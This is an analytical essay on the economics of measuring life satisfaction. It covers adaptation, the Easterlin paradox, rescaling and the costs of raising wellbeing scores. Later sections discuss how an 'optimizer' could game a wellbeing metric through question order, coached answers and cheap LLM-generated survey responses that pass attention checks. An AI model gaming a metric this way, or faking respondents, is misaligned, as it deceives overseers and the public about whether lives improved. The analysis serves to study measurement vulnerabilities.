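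In these studies, a job or a relationship affects life satisfaction mainly while the person has it, whereas the excitement of a wedding or a new baby wears off. This pattern supports neither a universal set point nor permanent effects. Some of the measured fading may reflect changes in what people mean by a given number rather than adaptation. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* examines this problem.

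### How fading raises the price

Suppose a program raises someone's life satisfaction by b points and the gain then decays at a constant rate λ per year. After t years, b × e^(−λt) points remain. Adding up the gain over all future years gives

total WELLBYs = b/λ

and a program that costs C per person therefore costs C × λ/b per WELLBY. Doubling the decay rate doubles the price, just as halving the initial gain does. If the gain halves every h years, λ is 0.693/h, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. In terms of Frederick and Loewenstein's model, λ equals −ln(1 − a), so a speed of adaptation of 0.5 per year corresponds to a gain that halves every year.

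A $1,000 program that at first adds one point of life satisfaction yields 1/0.693 = 1.44 WELLBYs, at $693 each, if the gain halves every year. If the gain instead stays at one point for 20 years and then disappears, the program yields 20 WELLBYs, at $50 each. A survey taken just after the program would show the same gain in both cases, but each WELLBY costs 14 times as much when the gain halves every year.

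If people adapt only partially, even a small lasting gain can make a large difference to the total. Suppose 80% of a one-point gain halves every year while the other 20% lasts for 20 years. The fading part contributes 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.15 WELLBYs and the lasting part contributes 0.2 × 20 = 4, so most of the value comes from the lasting part.

| What happens to a one-point gain | WELLBYs | Cost per WELLBY |
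|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 1.44 | $693 |
| Four fifths halves every year, one fifth lasts 20 years | 5.15 | $194 |
| Halves every five years | 7.21 | $139 |
| Lasts 20 years undiminished | 20 | $50 |

This is why evaluators argue so much about duration. A trial that ends after six months measures b fairly well but λ poorly, so the evaluator has to assume what happens in the remaining years. GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, for example, made different assumptions about StrongMinds. Asking recipients to forecast their own satisfaction would not solve the problem. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2015) compared people's predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with their later answers. It found systematic errors after marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability, partly because people had not foreseen that they would adapt.

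In a randomized trial in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families living in shacks made of materials such as cardboard and tin received prefabricated houses. Replication Index reports that their satisfaction with their quality of life rose at first, but that the whole gain disappeared within about 28 months. If the gain declined in a straight line, each point of initial gain produced about 1.2 WELLBYs, less than the worst case in the table.

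Yet the families remained more satisfied with their housing. Schimmack doubts that housing is unimportant to them, and suggests that people asked about life as a whole think of whatever comes to mind most easily, which is seldom a housing problem that has been fixed. If so, the gain in life satisfaction faded partly because of the question asked. Providing houses would then be a poor way for an optimizer to raise life satisfaction scores, even where the people living in them still value them. Premise 2 is about the cost of raising the score, and the score can understate how much someone's life has improved.

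In the Swedish lottery study, by contrast, winners' gains showed no sign of fading. Among players surveyed at least 11 years after the draw, the effect on life satisfaction was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000 won, higher than in the full sample. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, so this does not show that the benefit grows, but Lindqvist and colleagues could reject complete adaptation. Winners tend to spend their money slowly, which may help explain why the benefit lasts.

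Adaptation is therefore a poor explanation for the cost of about $70,000 per WELLBY in that study. The cost is high because $100,000 adds only about 0.07 points to life satisfaction in the first place. If that gain had halved every year, each WELLBY would have cost nearly $1 million. The researchers surveyed nobody within five years of a win, so they could have missed a larger early gain. But an extra 0.07 points that halved every year would add only about 0.1 WELLBYs to the 1.4 that a $100,000 prize produces over 20 years.

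### When preventing harm is the better purchase

If people recover slowly or never from some harms, an optimizer could produce more WELLBYs by preventing them than by providing gains that wear off. Armenta and colleagues argue that people adapt faster and more completely to good events than to bad ones. By the formula above, preventing a one-point loss that would have lasted 20 years produces as many WELLBYs as 14 one-point gains that halve every year.

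Disability is the strongest candidate. Besides the panel studies, Schimmack describes a survey in which people who had acquired a mobility disability were less satisfied with life than people born with one, even if they had lived with it for decades. If time alone brought adaptation, the people who had been disabled for decades should have caught up.

Many of the people in the panels who became disabled were older adults whose health was already declining, so this evidence may not apply well to a young person who recovers from an accident and gets good support. These older adults would also have had fewer years to live with the loss, so preventing it would yield fewer WELLBYs than the 20-year example assumes.

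The asymmetry is also less general than Armenta and colleagues suggest. If we treat each of Haehner and colleagues' estimates as covering one year, and a standard deviation as 1.9 points, marriage adds about 1.3 WELLBYs over the four years around the wedding. Over an equivalent period, widowhood subtracts about 2.0, but unemployment subtracts only about 0.6. The unemployment figure is an average over everyone who lost a job, and the loss would be larger for people who stayed out of work for years. Helping the long-term unemployed back to work might therefore raise life satisfaction more than preventing brief spells between jobs.

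Prevention has a further cost because a program usually has to protect many people to spare one of them. If it costs C per person and lowers each person's risk by p, it spends C/p for every harm it prevents. For example, a safety program that costs $10 per person and lowers the chance of a disabling injury by 1 in 1,000 spends $10,000 per prevented injury. If the injury would have lowered a person's life satisfaction by one point for 20 years, the program costs $500 per WELLBY, less than the $693 for a gain that halves every year. If half of the loss would have faded at that same rate, the program costs about $930 per WELLBY, more than the $693. With a risk reduction of only 1 in 10,000, it would cost at least $5,000 per WELLBY.

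Prevention can still be very cheap when the harm is common and the remedy costs little. The cheapest program in the Happier Lives Institute's review, Pure Earth's campaign against lead exposure, is preventive. An optimizer will find such programs only if someone scores it against what would have happened without them. A ministry judged on whether the average rose since last year gets little visible credit for preventing injuries.

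## Do national averages rise as countries grow richer?

Average life satisfaction has risen in most countries with long records, but it has not risen faster in the countries whose economies grew faster. At any one time, though, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people, and richer countries have higher averages. Economists call this combination the Easterlin paradox, after Richard Easterlin, who described it in 1974. Economic growth is the usual way of improving a whole country's circumstances at once. If growth doesn't raise average satisfaction, an optimizer with a national target can't rely on it to raise its score.

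### Testing the paradox with long-run trends

Easterlin's first long series covered only the United States, but the modern version of the paradox concerns trends in many countries. In *The Easterlin Paradox* (2022), Easterlin and O'Connor explain how to test it. They fit a straight line through each country's happiness averages to get the change in points per year, and calculate how fast its GDP per person grew over the same years after inflation. Then they check whether happiness rose faster in countries where GDP per person grew faster.

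One country is not enough to test whether economic growth raises happiness. Most economies grow in the long run, so almost any country where happiness rose will seem to confirm that it does.

Easterlin and O'Connor used two sources. The first combines the World Values Survey with a European sister survey, in which people rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. It has usable series of 12 to 39 years for 67 countries. The second, the Gallup World Poll, uses the ladder question and covers 123 countries, but only for 12 to 15 years. The main test leaves out post-communist countries whose happiness records start too late to show a full economic cycle.

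In the 54 remaining countries of the World Values data, each extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with a gain of 0.001 points of life satisfaction per year. In the 96 remaining Gallup countries, the figure was 0.002. Neither differs significantly from zero. If these estimates were exact, a country would have to grow one percentage point faster for 1,000 years (World Values) or 500 years (Gallup) to gain one extra point of life satisfaction.

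The largest slope Easterlin and O'Connor found, 0.01, comes from post-communist countries in the Gallup data. It implies that growing one percentage point faster would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. O'Connor (2026), in a review also titled *The Easterlin Paradox*, cites this figure to show how little growth does for happiness. But the effect is larger than it sounds, because an economy that grows one percentage point faster for a century ends up about 2.7 times as large as it would have been. A one-point gain from that growth is about 0.7 points per doubling of income. Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* reports that, within a country, doubling a household's income is associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. On the largest estimate, growth would therefore raise happiness by more than a comparison of rich and poor people would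 predict.

| Comparison | Extra points per year for each extra percentage point of growth | Years to gain one point | Points per doubling of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 54 countries | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| Gallup, 96 countries | 0.002 | 500 | 0.14 |
| Gallup, 27 post-communist countries | 0.01 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Richer and poorer people within a country | 0.004, if the same relationship held over time | 230 | 0.3 |

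The case for the paradox therefore depends on two imprecise slopes, 0.001 and 0.002. The World Values slope has a standard error of 0.002, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.005. The top of that range equals about 0.35 points per doubling of income, so the data can't rule out that doubling everybody's income helps each person as much as doubling only that person's income would. They do seem to rule out the steeper slope found by comparing rich and poor countries, which is roughly half a point per doubling.

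These slopes also imply how much extra output goes with one WELLBY. In a country with a GDP of $50,000 per person, 1% more output is $500 per person each year. If that goes with a rise of 0.001 points, one WELLBY corresponds to $500,000 of output. If the rise is 0.01 points, it corresponds to $50,000. The Swedish lottery figure of about $70,000 is near the low end of this range. People also spend the extra output, so these figures aren't the cost of a policy. But they suggest that growth alone is a slow way to raise the score in a rich country.

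### Why critics find that growth raises happiness

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that there is no Easterlin paradox. In their analysis, people become happier as their countries grow richer, by roughly as much as the happiness gap between rich and poor countries would suggest. They also challenged one of Easterlin's best-known examples, Japan, where reported happiness stayed flat through decades of rapid growth. The Japanese survey had changed its questions, so its early and late answers were not comparable. Plant (2022), in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that Easterlin had the better case.

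Much of the disagreement comes from how many years the data cover. Happiness tends to fall in a recession and recover with the economy. Suppose a country's average happiness falls from 7.0 to 6.6 during a recession and returns to 7.0 over the next six years, while GDP falls by 5% and then grows by 15%. A series that begins at the bottom of the recession shows happiness and GDP rising together, while one that begins before the recession shows GDP up by 9% and happiness unchanged. Both are accurate, but only the longer series helps show whether happiness rises with long-run growth.

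Easterlin and O'Connor accuse their critics of using series that are too short. In a 2012 article, Daniel Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers used four waves of the World Values Survey, although a fifth had been available for four years. Most countries' series therefore covered only about a decade. They also split European series, some 30 years long, into ten-year pieces.

The length of the series matters. When Easterlin and O'Connor lowered their minimum for the Gallup data from 12 years to 10, a significant positive relationship appeared. They take this as a sign that short-run recoveries were affecting the result. But it also shows that the Gallup result is fragile, since those series average only 14 years. The World Values series average 28 years, so they are a better test.

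The choice of countries also affects the result, mainly because of the collapse of communism. Output in Eastern Europe fell steeply, usually in the 1990s, and people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare. In 13 countries, including Slovenia and Ukraine, the World Values series began near or after the low point, so it covers only the recovery. These countries' economies grew by an average of 5.1% a year and their life satisfaction rose by 0.092 points a year, compared with 2.3% and 0.002 points in rich countries. Including them makes the relationship between growth and happiness look positive across the whole sample.

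Easterlin and O'Connor leave the 13 countries out of their main test. Surveys from Hungary and part of Russia in the early 1980s suggest that happiness had fallen before it recovered. Among the 13 countries, happiness did not recover faster where the economy grew faster. Excluding them makes sense in a test of long-run trends, but it removes many of the fastest-growing economies, which makes a modest effect of growth harder to detect.

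Researchers still disagree about poor countries. In their Economics Observatory article, Ekaterina Oparina, Andrew Clark and Richard Layard report that wellbeing rose with economic growth in low- and middle-income countries but not in high-income ones. They used Gallup data from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, which they acknowledge is a short period. It also begins during a global recession. Easterlin and O'Connor found no significant relationship between growth and wellbeing in 71 less-developed countries over slightly longer periods.

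O'Connor also discusses individual countries. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, according to the figures in the review, but its average life satisfaction fell. India's average stagnated during rapid growth, and Brazil's rose only modestly while its GDP more than doubled. These cases show that growth in a poor country does not guarantee higher reported life satisfaction, but they leave open whether it makes a difference on average.

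### When everybody's income rises together

Easterlin's main explanation is social comparison, in which people judge what they have against what others around them have. Easterlin and O'Connor illustrate it with height. A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall seems tall in India, where the male average is 5 feet 6, but not in the United States, where it is 5 feet 10. Similarly, a person whose income doubles moves ahead of their neighbors, but not if everyone else's income doubles too.

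A simple formula separates the two effects:

satisfaction = a × log₂(own income) + b × log₂(own income / average income)

Because the logarithms are to base 2, a doubling of income adds one to each logarithm it affects. A person's satisfaction rises by a + b if only their income doubles, but by just a if everyone's does, because the ratio in the second term stays the same. With 0.3 points for one person's doubling and 0.07 for a whole country's, b is 0.23, so relative position would account for about three quarters of the individual gain. With the Gallup figure of 0.14 for the country, it would account for about half. These shares are rough, since the national slopes are imprecise and happier people may also earn more.

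People also get used to their own higher incomes. But adaptation alone can't explain the paradox, because it would erode richer people's advantage in wellbeing over poorer people too.

Average happiness drops in recessions, which is hard to explain by social comparison. When all incomes fall together, relative positions stay roughly the same, so average happiness should hardly change. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that people in a recession compare their income with what they earned before, because their mortgage payments and rent don't shrink when their pay does. People also feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the standard of comparison changes with the direction of the economy.

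If people compare themselves mainly with their compatriots, it also isn't obvious why Danes are more satisfied than Nigerians. O'Connor describes Easterlin's answer, the head-start hypothesis. The countries of northwestern Europe were the first to industrialize and the first to adopt safety nets, worker protections and policies for stable employment. On this view, the policies, not the income, made people happier. Alternatively, growth might have raised happiness over a much longer period than surveys cover. Easterlin and O'Connor object that poor countries should then show the same effect today, but whether they do is still disputed.

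If social comparison is strong, the earlier estimates of cost per WELLBY for lottery prizes and cash transfers are too low for a national program. An optimizer whose score covers only some people could also exploit comparison. A company judged on its employees' life satisfaction could pay them more than other firms do, and some of their gain would come with losses among people the score leaves out. A government judged on the national average would have much less opportunity to do this.

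### Could lives improve while the answers stay the same?

Lives can improve while the average stays flat if people change what they mean by the numbers, which is called rescaling. The ladder question is open to rescaling because its top step is the best possible life for the person answering. An American in 1959 would not have pictured video calls with grandchildren abroad as part of that life.

Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10 in 1990. By 2020 her life has improved to what she would have rated 8.4 in 1990. But the best life she can imagine has also risen, from 10 to 12 on her 1990 scale, while the worst is still 0. She is now 8.4/12, or 70%, of the way from the worst life to the best, so she answers 7 again. Her satisfaction has risen by 1.4 points on the 1990 scale, but a national average of answers like hers would stay flat.

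Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, give a general formula:

reported satisfaction = (h − k) / d

Here h is the person's satisfaction in the original units, k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up, and d is the factor by which the scale has stretched. The woman's scale stretched while its bottom stayed fixed, so k = 0 and d = 1.2. If both ends of her scale had instead moved up by 1.4 points, k would be 1.4 and d would be 1, and she would still answer 7.

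Unlike social comparison and adaptation, rescaling changes the answer without changing the feeling. If rising standards have left the woman no more satisfied, her second 7 is accurate. If she has rescaled, she is more satisfied but grades more strictly. The series of answers is the same in both cases, and Prati and Senik say that no study has conclusively separated the two.

If rescaling is the right explanation, people's memories can help reconstruct how satisfaction changed. Suppose a country averages 6.5 in both 1960 and 1965, but people in 1965 rate their lives of five years earlier at 6.0. If they are grading both years on their 1965 scale, satisfaction has risen by half a point. Adding up such gaps gives a corrected series. Prati and Senik applied this method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008 and found that satisfaction rose substantially, roughly in line with GDP per person. *Scaling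 the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) puts corrected satisfaction at the end of the period 80% to 140% above what people had reported.

The method depends heavily on memory. If people remember the past as half a point worse than it was, the calculation would add half a point every five years, or five points in 50 years, in a country where nothing had changed. Prati and Senik correct for such errors, but they must assume that the average error is the same whether a memory is one year old or five. They tested this assumption by asking people to recall their past income bracket, which has a fixed meaning, but people may remember their feelings less reliably than their income.

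Crises make rescaling more intuitive. Ukrainians' average life satisfaction was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. Averages around the world also hardly moved in 2020, when more than half the world's population was under lockdown. After Prati and Senik's correction, satisfaction fell in both cases. It seems more likely that Ukrainians lowered their idea of a good life than that the war left them equally satisfied. But millions had fled the country, so the two surveys sampled different populations. Even if Ukrainians did rescale during the war, that does not show that rescaling also hid decades of American progress.

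Earlier studies based on memory found less rescaling. Harrison says it affects around 10% of respondents, citing Mark Fabian's work on "scale norming" (his term for rescaling) and an earlier study by Prati and Senik. Caspar Kaiser was the first to correct wellbeing data in this way, using a question about whether people were more or less satisfied than a year ago. Most of the estimated effects of people's circumstances stayed the same size after his correction. This is reassuring for studies of individual life events but less so for national trends, because a change too small to matter over one year could add up over fifty.

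Harrison tested for rescaling without using memories. If the scale stretches, each point covers more satisfaction, so the same event should move people's answers less. Harrison used about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022 to look at unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, starting a relationship and moving in together. The average effect of these events fell by about 35%. If the events matter as much to people as they used to, one point today equals about 1.5 of the earlier points (1/0.65). Germany's recent average of about 7.4 would then be around 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

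That figure is probably too high. A stretched scale should shrink the effect of every event, but the effect of separation did not clearly change, and the estimated effect of a partner's death grew by about 17%. Harrison notes that this last estimate is imprecise, ranging from a 47% decrease to a 72% increase. The effect of unemployment roughly halved, but the scarcity of German jobs in the 1990s could explain part of that. The corrected average also rises faster than GDP from 2015 onward, which is hard to believe. The results are consistent with some stretching but don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

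### How evenly people space the numbers

Rescaling occurs when a 7 means different things in different years. This can happen even if the step from 3 to 4 is always as large as the step from 7 to 8, just as evenly spaced marks on a rubber ruler stay evenly spaced when someone stretches it. Evidence of even spacing therefore can't rule out rescaling.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, directly measured how people space the numbers on a life satisfaction scale. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to arrange sliders on a line to show how far apart the numbers were when they answered. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout would not suggest an answer. They scored each person's spacing from 0, if the steps were perfectly equal, to 1, if a single step covered the whole range.

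The average score was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36% said they had wanted equal steps, and very few scored above 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 10, a score of 0.174 means a person's steps typically differ from their average step by about half, so one step might be worth 0.5 points and another 1.5.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced the results of 73 economics papers to see whether this matters. With realistically uneven spacing between the numbers, about 25% of the estimated effects could switch between positive and negative. If researchers knew only the order of the numbers and not the distances between them, about 60% could switch. The papers' main findings were much less likely to reverse, and realistic unevenness could reverse almost none of the statistically significant ones.

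The relative sizes of effects were less certain, including how much income would make up for being unemployed. This affects comparisons of cost per WELLBY, because StrongMinds' clients start at around 3 and Swedish lottery players at around 7. If a step near 7 were worth three times as much as a step near 3, the comparison would be off by a factor of three. Therapy in Uganda would still be far cheaper, because $70,000 per WELLBY is 2,800 times as much as $25.

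Some respondents also use only a few points on the scale. *A critique of the econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2017) found that Canadians with less education were more likely to choose 0, 5 or 10. Correcting for this habit increased the estimated effects of income and education, so income may raise life satisfaction somewhat more than the usual estimates suggest.

### Progress that does not raise the score

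If rescaling is large, improving lives costs less than we would estimate from reported answers. Suppose it costs $14,000 a year to improve the woman's life by 1.4 points in 1990 units, or $10,000 per WELLBY. If the best life she can imagine rises from 10 to 11 in those units, her answer rises from 7 to only 8.4/1.1 = 7.64, and each reported point costs about $22,000. If it rises to 12, she still answers 7, and the money buys no reported improvement.

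An optimizer rewarded for raising the score gets no credit for progress that rescaling hides. Like social comparison and adaptation, rescaling therefore increases the resources needed to raise the score by improving lives, which makes tampering more attractive. If people's satisfaction really has stagnated, they lose little satisfaction when the optimizer gives up on growth, but if they have only begun to rate their lives more strictly, they miss out on real gains. The Ukrainian figures suggest that a government could also make lives much worse without a lasting fall in its score.

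Rescaling probably matters more for scores that track a country over decades than for short trials. National standards seem to change slowly in normal times, so a good program can still raise its participants' scores the following year.

Statisticians could try to correct the score using people's memories of the past, and Prati and Senik explain how future surveys could collect those memories. But an optimizer could then raise the corrected score by persuading people that their lives used to be worse.

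### Countries where happiness rose

Whatever explains the paradox, reported happiness can rise for a long time. In the World Values data, life satisfaction in less-developed countries rose by an average of 0.024 points a year, or about a quarter of a point per decade. National averages also have plenty of room to rise. Citing the 2020 World Happiness Report, Easterlin and O'Connor note that more than 50 countries were closer to the worst possible life than to the best, and even the highest national average was below 8.

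Happiness in China and Japan did not follow their growth rates. China's economy grew rapidly in the 1990s, but happiness fell as people lost their jobs and the social safety net broke down. Happiness recovered after the government improved employment and the safety net. In Japan, happiness was fairly stable during the rapid growth of the 1980s and rose in the slower decades that followed. A study that Easterlin and O'Connor cite attributes the rise to a broader safety net. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets raise happiness more reliably than growth does. That may be right, but many other things changed in both countries, and neither case provides a cost per WELLBY.

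Growth may also work better under some conditions. O'Connor cites research by Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues on 46 countries, which found that growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness where income inequality was stable or falling and people's trust in one another did not fall. Growth is one possible way to raise the average, alongside jobs, safety nets and trust, and an optimizer would probably have to combine them to actually improve lives.

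All of these routes are slow. A government that raised the average by 0.024 points a year would add about 0.1 points in a four-year term. With samples of 3,000 people, the margin of error for the difference between two national averages is also about 0.1 points, so even a government that improved people's lives might have no clear rise to show by the next election.

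## How cheaply can wellbeing answers be moved while lives stay the same?

In early 2009, Gallup's interviewers asked half of their American respondents about politics just before the ladder question. Those respondents rated their lives about 0.6 points lower than the other half did. Gallup had split the sample at random, so the two halves' lives were equally good on average, and the gap came from the questionnaire. National scores in less-developed countries rise by an average of 0.024 points a year, so real improvement would take 25 years to move a score that far.

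This is the best evidence on how easily wellbeing answers move, but it concerns only the instrument. The evidence about respondents comes mostly from Chinese press reports and blogs. The evidence about the record comes from a test of software that fills in surveys and a calculation of how such software could affect opinion polls.

### Political questions before the ladder question

In January 2008, Gallup began phoning 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day for a survey of health and wellbeing. Because it was an election year, interviewers first asked political questions, such as which candidate the person would vote for, and immediately afterward asked the ladder question. *Adjustments to Gallup-Healthways Life Evaluation Scores* explains that Gallup had put political questions first in its polls for decades.

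*The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), by the economist Angus Deaton, describes a sharp drop in the average ladder score on Election Day and a spike when Barack Obama took office. The largest change in three years came on April 6, 2009, when the score rose as much as it normally would if GDP per person more than doubled. Deaton looked for an explanation in that day's news and found an earthquake in Italy, a new US defense budget and a country music award for Carrie Underwood.

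The cause was the questionnaire. Gallup had dropped or changed political questions as the election passed and President Bush left office, and its analysts noticed that ladder scores moved at the same times. From January 6, 2009, they ran an experiment in which half of each day's sample still heard political questions first, while the other half began with the ladder question. That produced the gap of 0.6 points. On inauguration day, when interviewers asked neither half about politics, the gap was only 0.15, which chance could easily produce with about 500 people in each half.

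On April 6, Gallup added a buffer question after the political questions to shift people's attention before the wellbeing question. It asked whether they were satisfied with their personal life today. The gap fell to less than 0.1 points, and the new question caused the jump in the national average. In August, Gallup stopped asking whether people were satisfied with how things were going in the United States and kept only a question about the president. After that, Deaton could no longer find a difference between the two halves.

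The World Happiness Report (2013) says the buffer question reduces the effect by over 80%, but warns that a buffer can have side effects. Someone who has just thought about their personal life may judge their whole life mainly by their family and relationships.

Deaton explains the original effect by saying that Americans dislike politics and politicians so much that a reminder of them worsens people's view of their own lives. At the time, only a quarter of the public approved of Congress. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found support for this explanation, because the question about the country's direction lowered people's ladder answers only if they disapproved of that direction.

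The effect also lasted beyond the next question. About 16 questions later, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Later still, they reported slightly more stress, but no less happiness, smiling or enjoyment. The political questions evidently changed how people judged their lives for some minutes, but there is no sign that they changed anything else.

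### Ten times the effect of the financial crisis

Gallup's data cover the worst American recession in decades, so Deaton could compare its effect on answers with that of the political questions. Unemployed people's ladder answers were 0.82 points lower than those of similar full-time employees. At that rate, about three quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the national average as much as the political questions did.

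The recession put far fewer people out of work. Deaton assumed a rise of five percentage points in unemployment and a fall of 5% in income, the largest changes consistent with the data. Each unit of log income goes with 0.41 ladder points, so the predicted fall in the average is

0.05 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.06 points

After correcting for the political questions, Deaton found that the average fell by 0.08, from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. The questions had moved the answers about ten times as much as the crisis was predicted to.

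That comparison uses the beginning and end of the period, and the score fell further during the winter of 2008–09 before it recovered. Deaton still judges the effect of the questions to be much larger than that of even the worst of the crisis. The comparison also uses averages, which hide larger individual losses. A person who lost their job suffered a bigger drop than the questions caused, and it lasted for months rather than minutes, but the national average barely changed because this happened to one person in twenty.

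Gallup later revised its published figures. It used answers to two questions about living standards from late in the interview to estimate what people would have said in 2008 without the political questions. This raised that year's average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%. The correction is half as large as the gap in the experiment, so the size of the effect is less certain for 2008 than for early 2009. Deaton thought the answers about living standards also needed correcting, because the political questions had lowered them too.

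### Question order can also raise scores

Gallup lowered its scores by accident, whereas an optimizer would want to raise them. If a survey asks political questions before the ladder question, removing them would raise the scores. An optimizer could also add questions about particular areas of life before the ladder question. *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction* reports that university students who rated their satisfaction with such areas first gave higher ratings of their life as a whole, on average.

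In that experiment, the change also made the overall ratings more reliable and more valid. A higher average can therefore be more accurate, and a statistical office could have good reasons to adopt the new order. It would mislead the public only if it compared the new average with last year's and presented the difference as progress.

The same question can affect different people's answers differently. Deaton and Stone found that the political questions shifted the comparison between age groups in favor of the elderly, and that African Americans' answers went up in some conditions. An optimizer would therefore have to test its questions on the population it wanted to influence, and test them again when the political mood changed.

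Choosing the day of the interview would achieve less. In Gallup's data, people report more enjoyment and less stress at weekends, but their ladder answers hardly vary over the week. Weekend interviews would therefore raise a score based on yesterday's feelings but not one based on the ladder question. Choosing whom to interview would work better. Americans aged 60 and over give higher ladder answers than the population as a whole, so a sample with too many of them has a higher average unless statisticians weight the answers to correct for it.

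Changes of this kind cost very little because the interviews take place anyway. If an extra question takes ten seconds, adding it to 1,000 interviews a day takes less than three hours of interviewers' time, which costs about $80 at $30 an hour. Dropping a question saves the same amount.

### Model answers in Jiangsu

Officials around Nanjing, in eastern China, reportedly went to much more trouble. Jiangsu province was conducting telephone surveys to check whether its residents had become a "well-off society", a major initiative of the provincial party secretary. The blogger Guo Yukuan retold a *Nanjing Morning News* investigation into how the town of Shiqiao prepared.

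According to the newspaper, residents received a booklet with sixteen questions and sample answers. The booklet listed the correct answer for the family's 2008 income as more than 8,000 yuan, and the correct answer to the last question, which asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 100, as between 90 and 100. Village officials also promised 2,000 yuan, about $290 at the time, to anyone who received a call from the survey and gave the correct answers.

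On the day of the survey, many residents waited for a call that never came. Some rang their home number from a mobile phone and heard a ringing tone, but the phone at home stayed silent. People who went to complain found more than 100 others with the same problem. Most of them were reportedly poor or had quarreled with village officials. Their phones worked again that afternoon, just after the survey ended.

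These are allegations by residents and a reporter. In Guo's account, no official admits anything about the booklet, the money or the phones, and nothing shows that anyone received the 2,000 yuan. The claim that someone cut off the phones on purpose rests on the timing and on who lost service, which suggest it but don't prove it.

A similar document from another county under Nanjing makes the booklet easier to believe. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate "Well-off Society" Survey Results* reproduces an answer sheet in which officials in Gaochun told residents to say that their living standards had improved in 2008 and that they were satisfied with their housing, the local roads and the air. In a note at the bottom, the officials asked residents to answer other questions, such as their age and address, truthfully. The same article translates a blogger's uncorroborated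 story that schools elsewhere in Jiangsu closed on the day of the survey so that pupils could get to the phone before their parents and recite the prepared answers.

Neither account includes the survey's results, so the size of the effect is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that honest answers from Shiqiao's residents would have averaged 70 out of 100, but half of those interviewed followed the booklet and said 95. The average would rise by 12.5 points to 82.5, equivalent to a rise of 1.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

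The score would also rise if interviewers couldn't reach poor households by phone. Suppose a fifth of households are poor and would answer 40 out of 100, while the rest would answer 70. The true average is 64. If interviewers reach only the better-off households, they will record 70 without anyone lying. That is a rise of 6 points, or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The promised reward suited the officials because they would owe money only to people the interviewers called. If the interviewers called 100 households and half gave the correct answers, the officials would owe 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. They would owe the same in a town ten times as large, but they would have to print more booklets.

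The officials would pay 2,000 yuan for each person who said 95 instead of 70, a difference of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about $120 per point. If the family's income was 8,000 yuan, the money would also raise it by 25% for one year. With a gain of 0.2 points for each doubling of income, that would raise actual life satisfaction by about 0.06 points, so the bribe would raise the reported score by around 40 times as much.

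Chinese law bans officials from prompting survey respondents, openly or by hints, to supply false data. The National Bureau of Statistics' *基本公共服务满意度调查制度* (2025), which sets the rules for a 2026 survey of satisfaction with public services, quotes the ban.

### Survey answers from software

An optimizer can also add survey answers that no person gave. Many surveys now recruit people from online panels, whose members answer questionnaires for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a synthetic respondent, a program that uses a language model to complete questionnaires as if it were a person.

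Completing a typical survey with the program cost about $0.05. Westwood compares this with a standard payment of $1.50, which would leave the person running the program a profit of $1.45. The direct cost of corrupting a survey can therefore be negative, and some people will submit false answers just for the payment, without caring how they affect the average.

Someone who cares what the answers are can steer them with a short instruction. Without one, 38% of the synthetic respondents preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. The share rose to 97% when Westwood told the program to favor the Republicans and fell to 1% when the instruction was to favor the Democrats.

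Westwood then used the published results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, to calculate how many false answers would have changed the results. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 would have put the other candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have given that candidate a lead larger than the margin of error. At five cents each, 97 answers would cost $4.85.

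The numbers are so small partly because the race was so close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is a lead of 16 people, so 17 false answers for the other side reverse it. A wellbeing average has no such tipping point. If n people give an average answer of A, and someone adds m false answers of 10, the average rises by

m × (10 − A) / (n + m)

With 3,000 real respondents and an average of 7, raising the score by 0.1 points takes 104 false answers, which would still cost only $5.20.

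However, Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would first have to create accounts on a panel, and the survey company would then have to select them. In the example, false answers make up 3.4% of the final sample. If the company selects panel members at random, about 3.4% of the panel's accounts must also be false, or some 3,500 accounts in a panel with 100,000 genuine members.

Westwood also thinks surveys that pick people by address or random phone number are probably immune. The national scores in the World Happiness Report come from telephone and face-to-face interviews, so this method would hardly affect them. A charity that uses an open web link to ask its clients how satisfied they are would be much more exposed.

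Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the threat is overstated. Completing one survey from a supplied link is far easier for a program than joining a managed panel, taking part repeatedly and escaping notice. Panel companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep long-term records of their members and look for signs of coordinated activity. Westwood showed that the program could pass the checks within a survey but did not test whether it could last in a panel.

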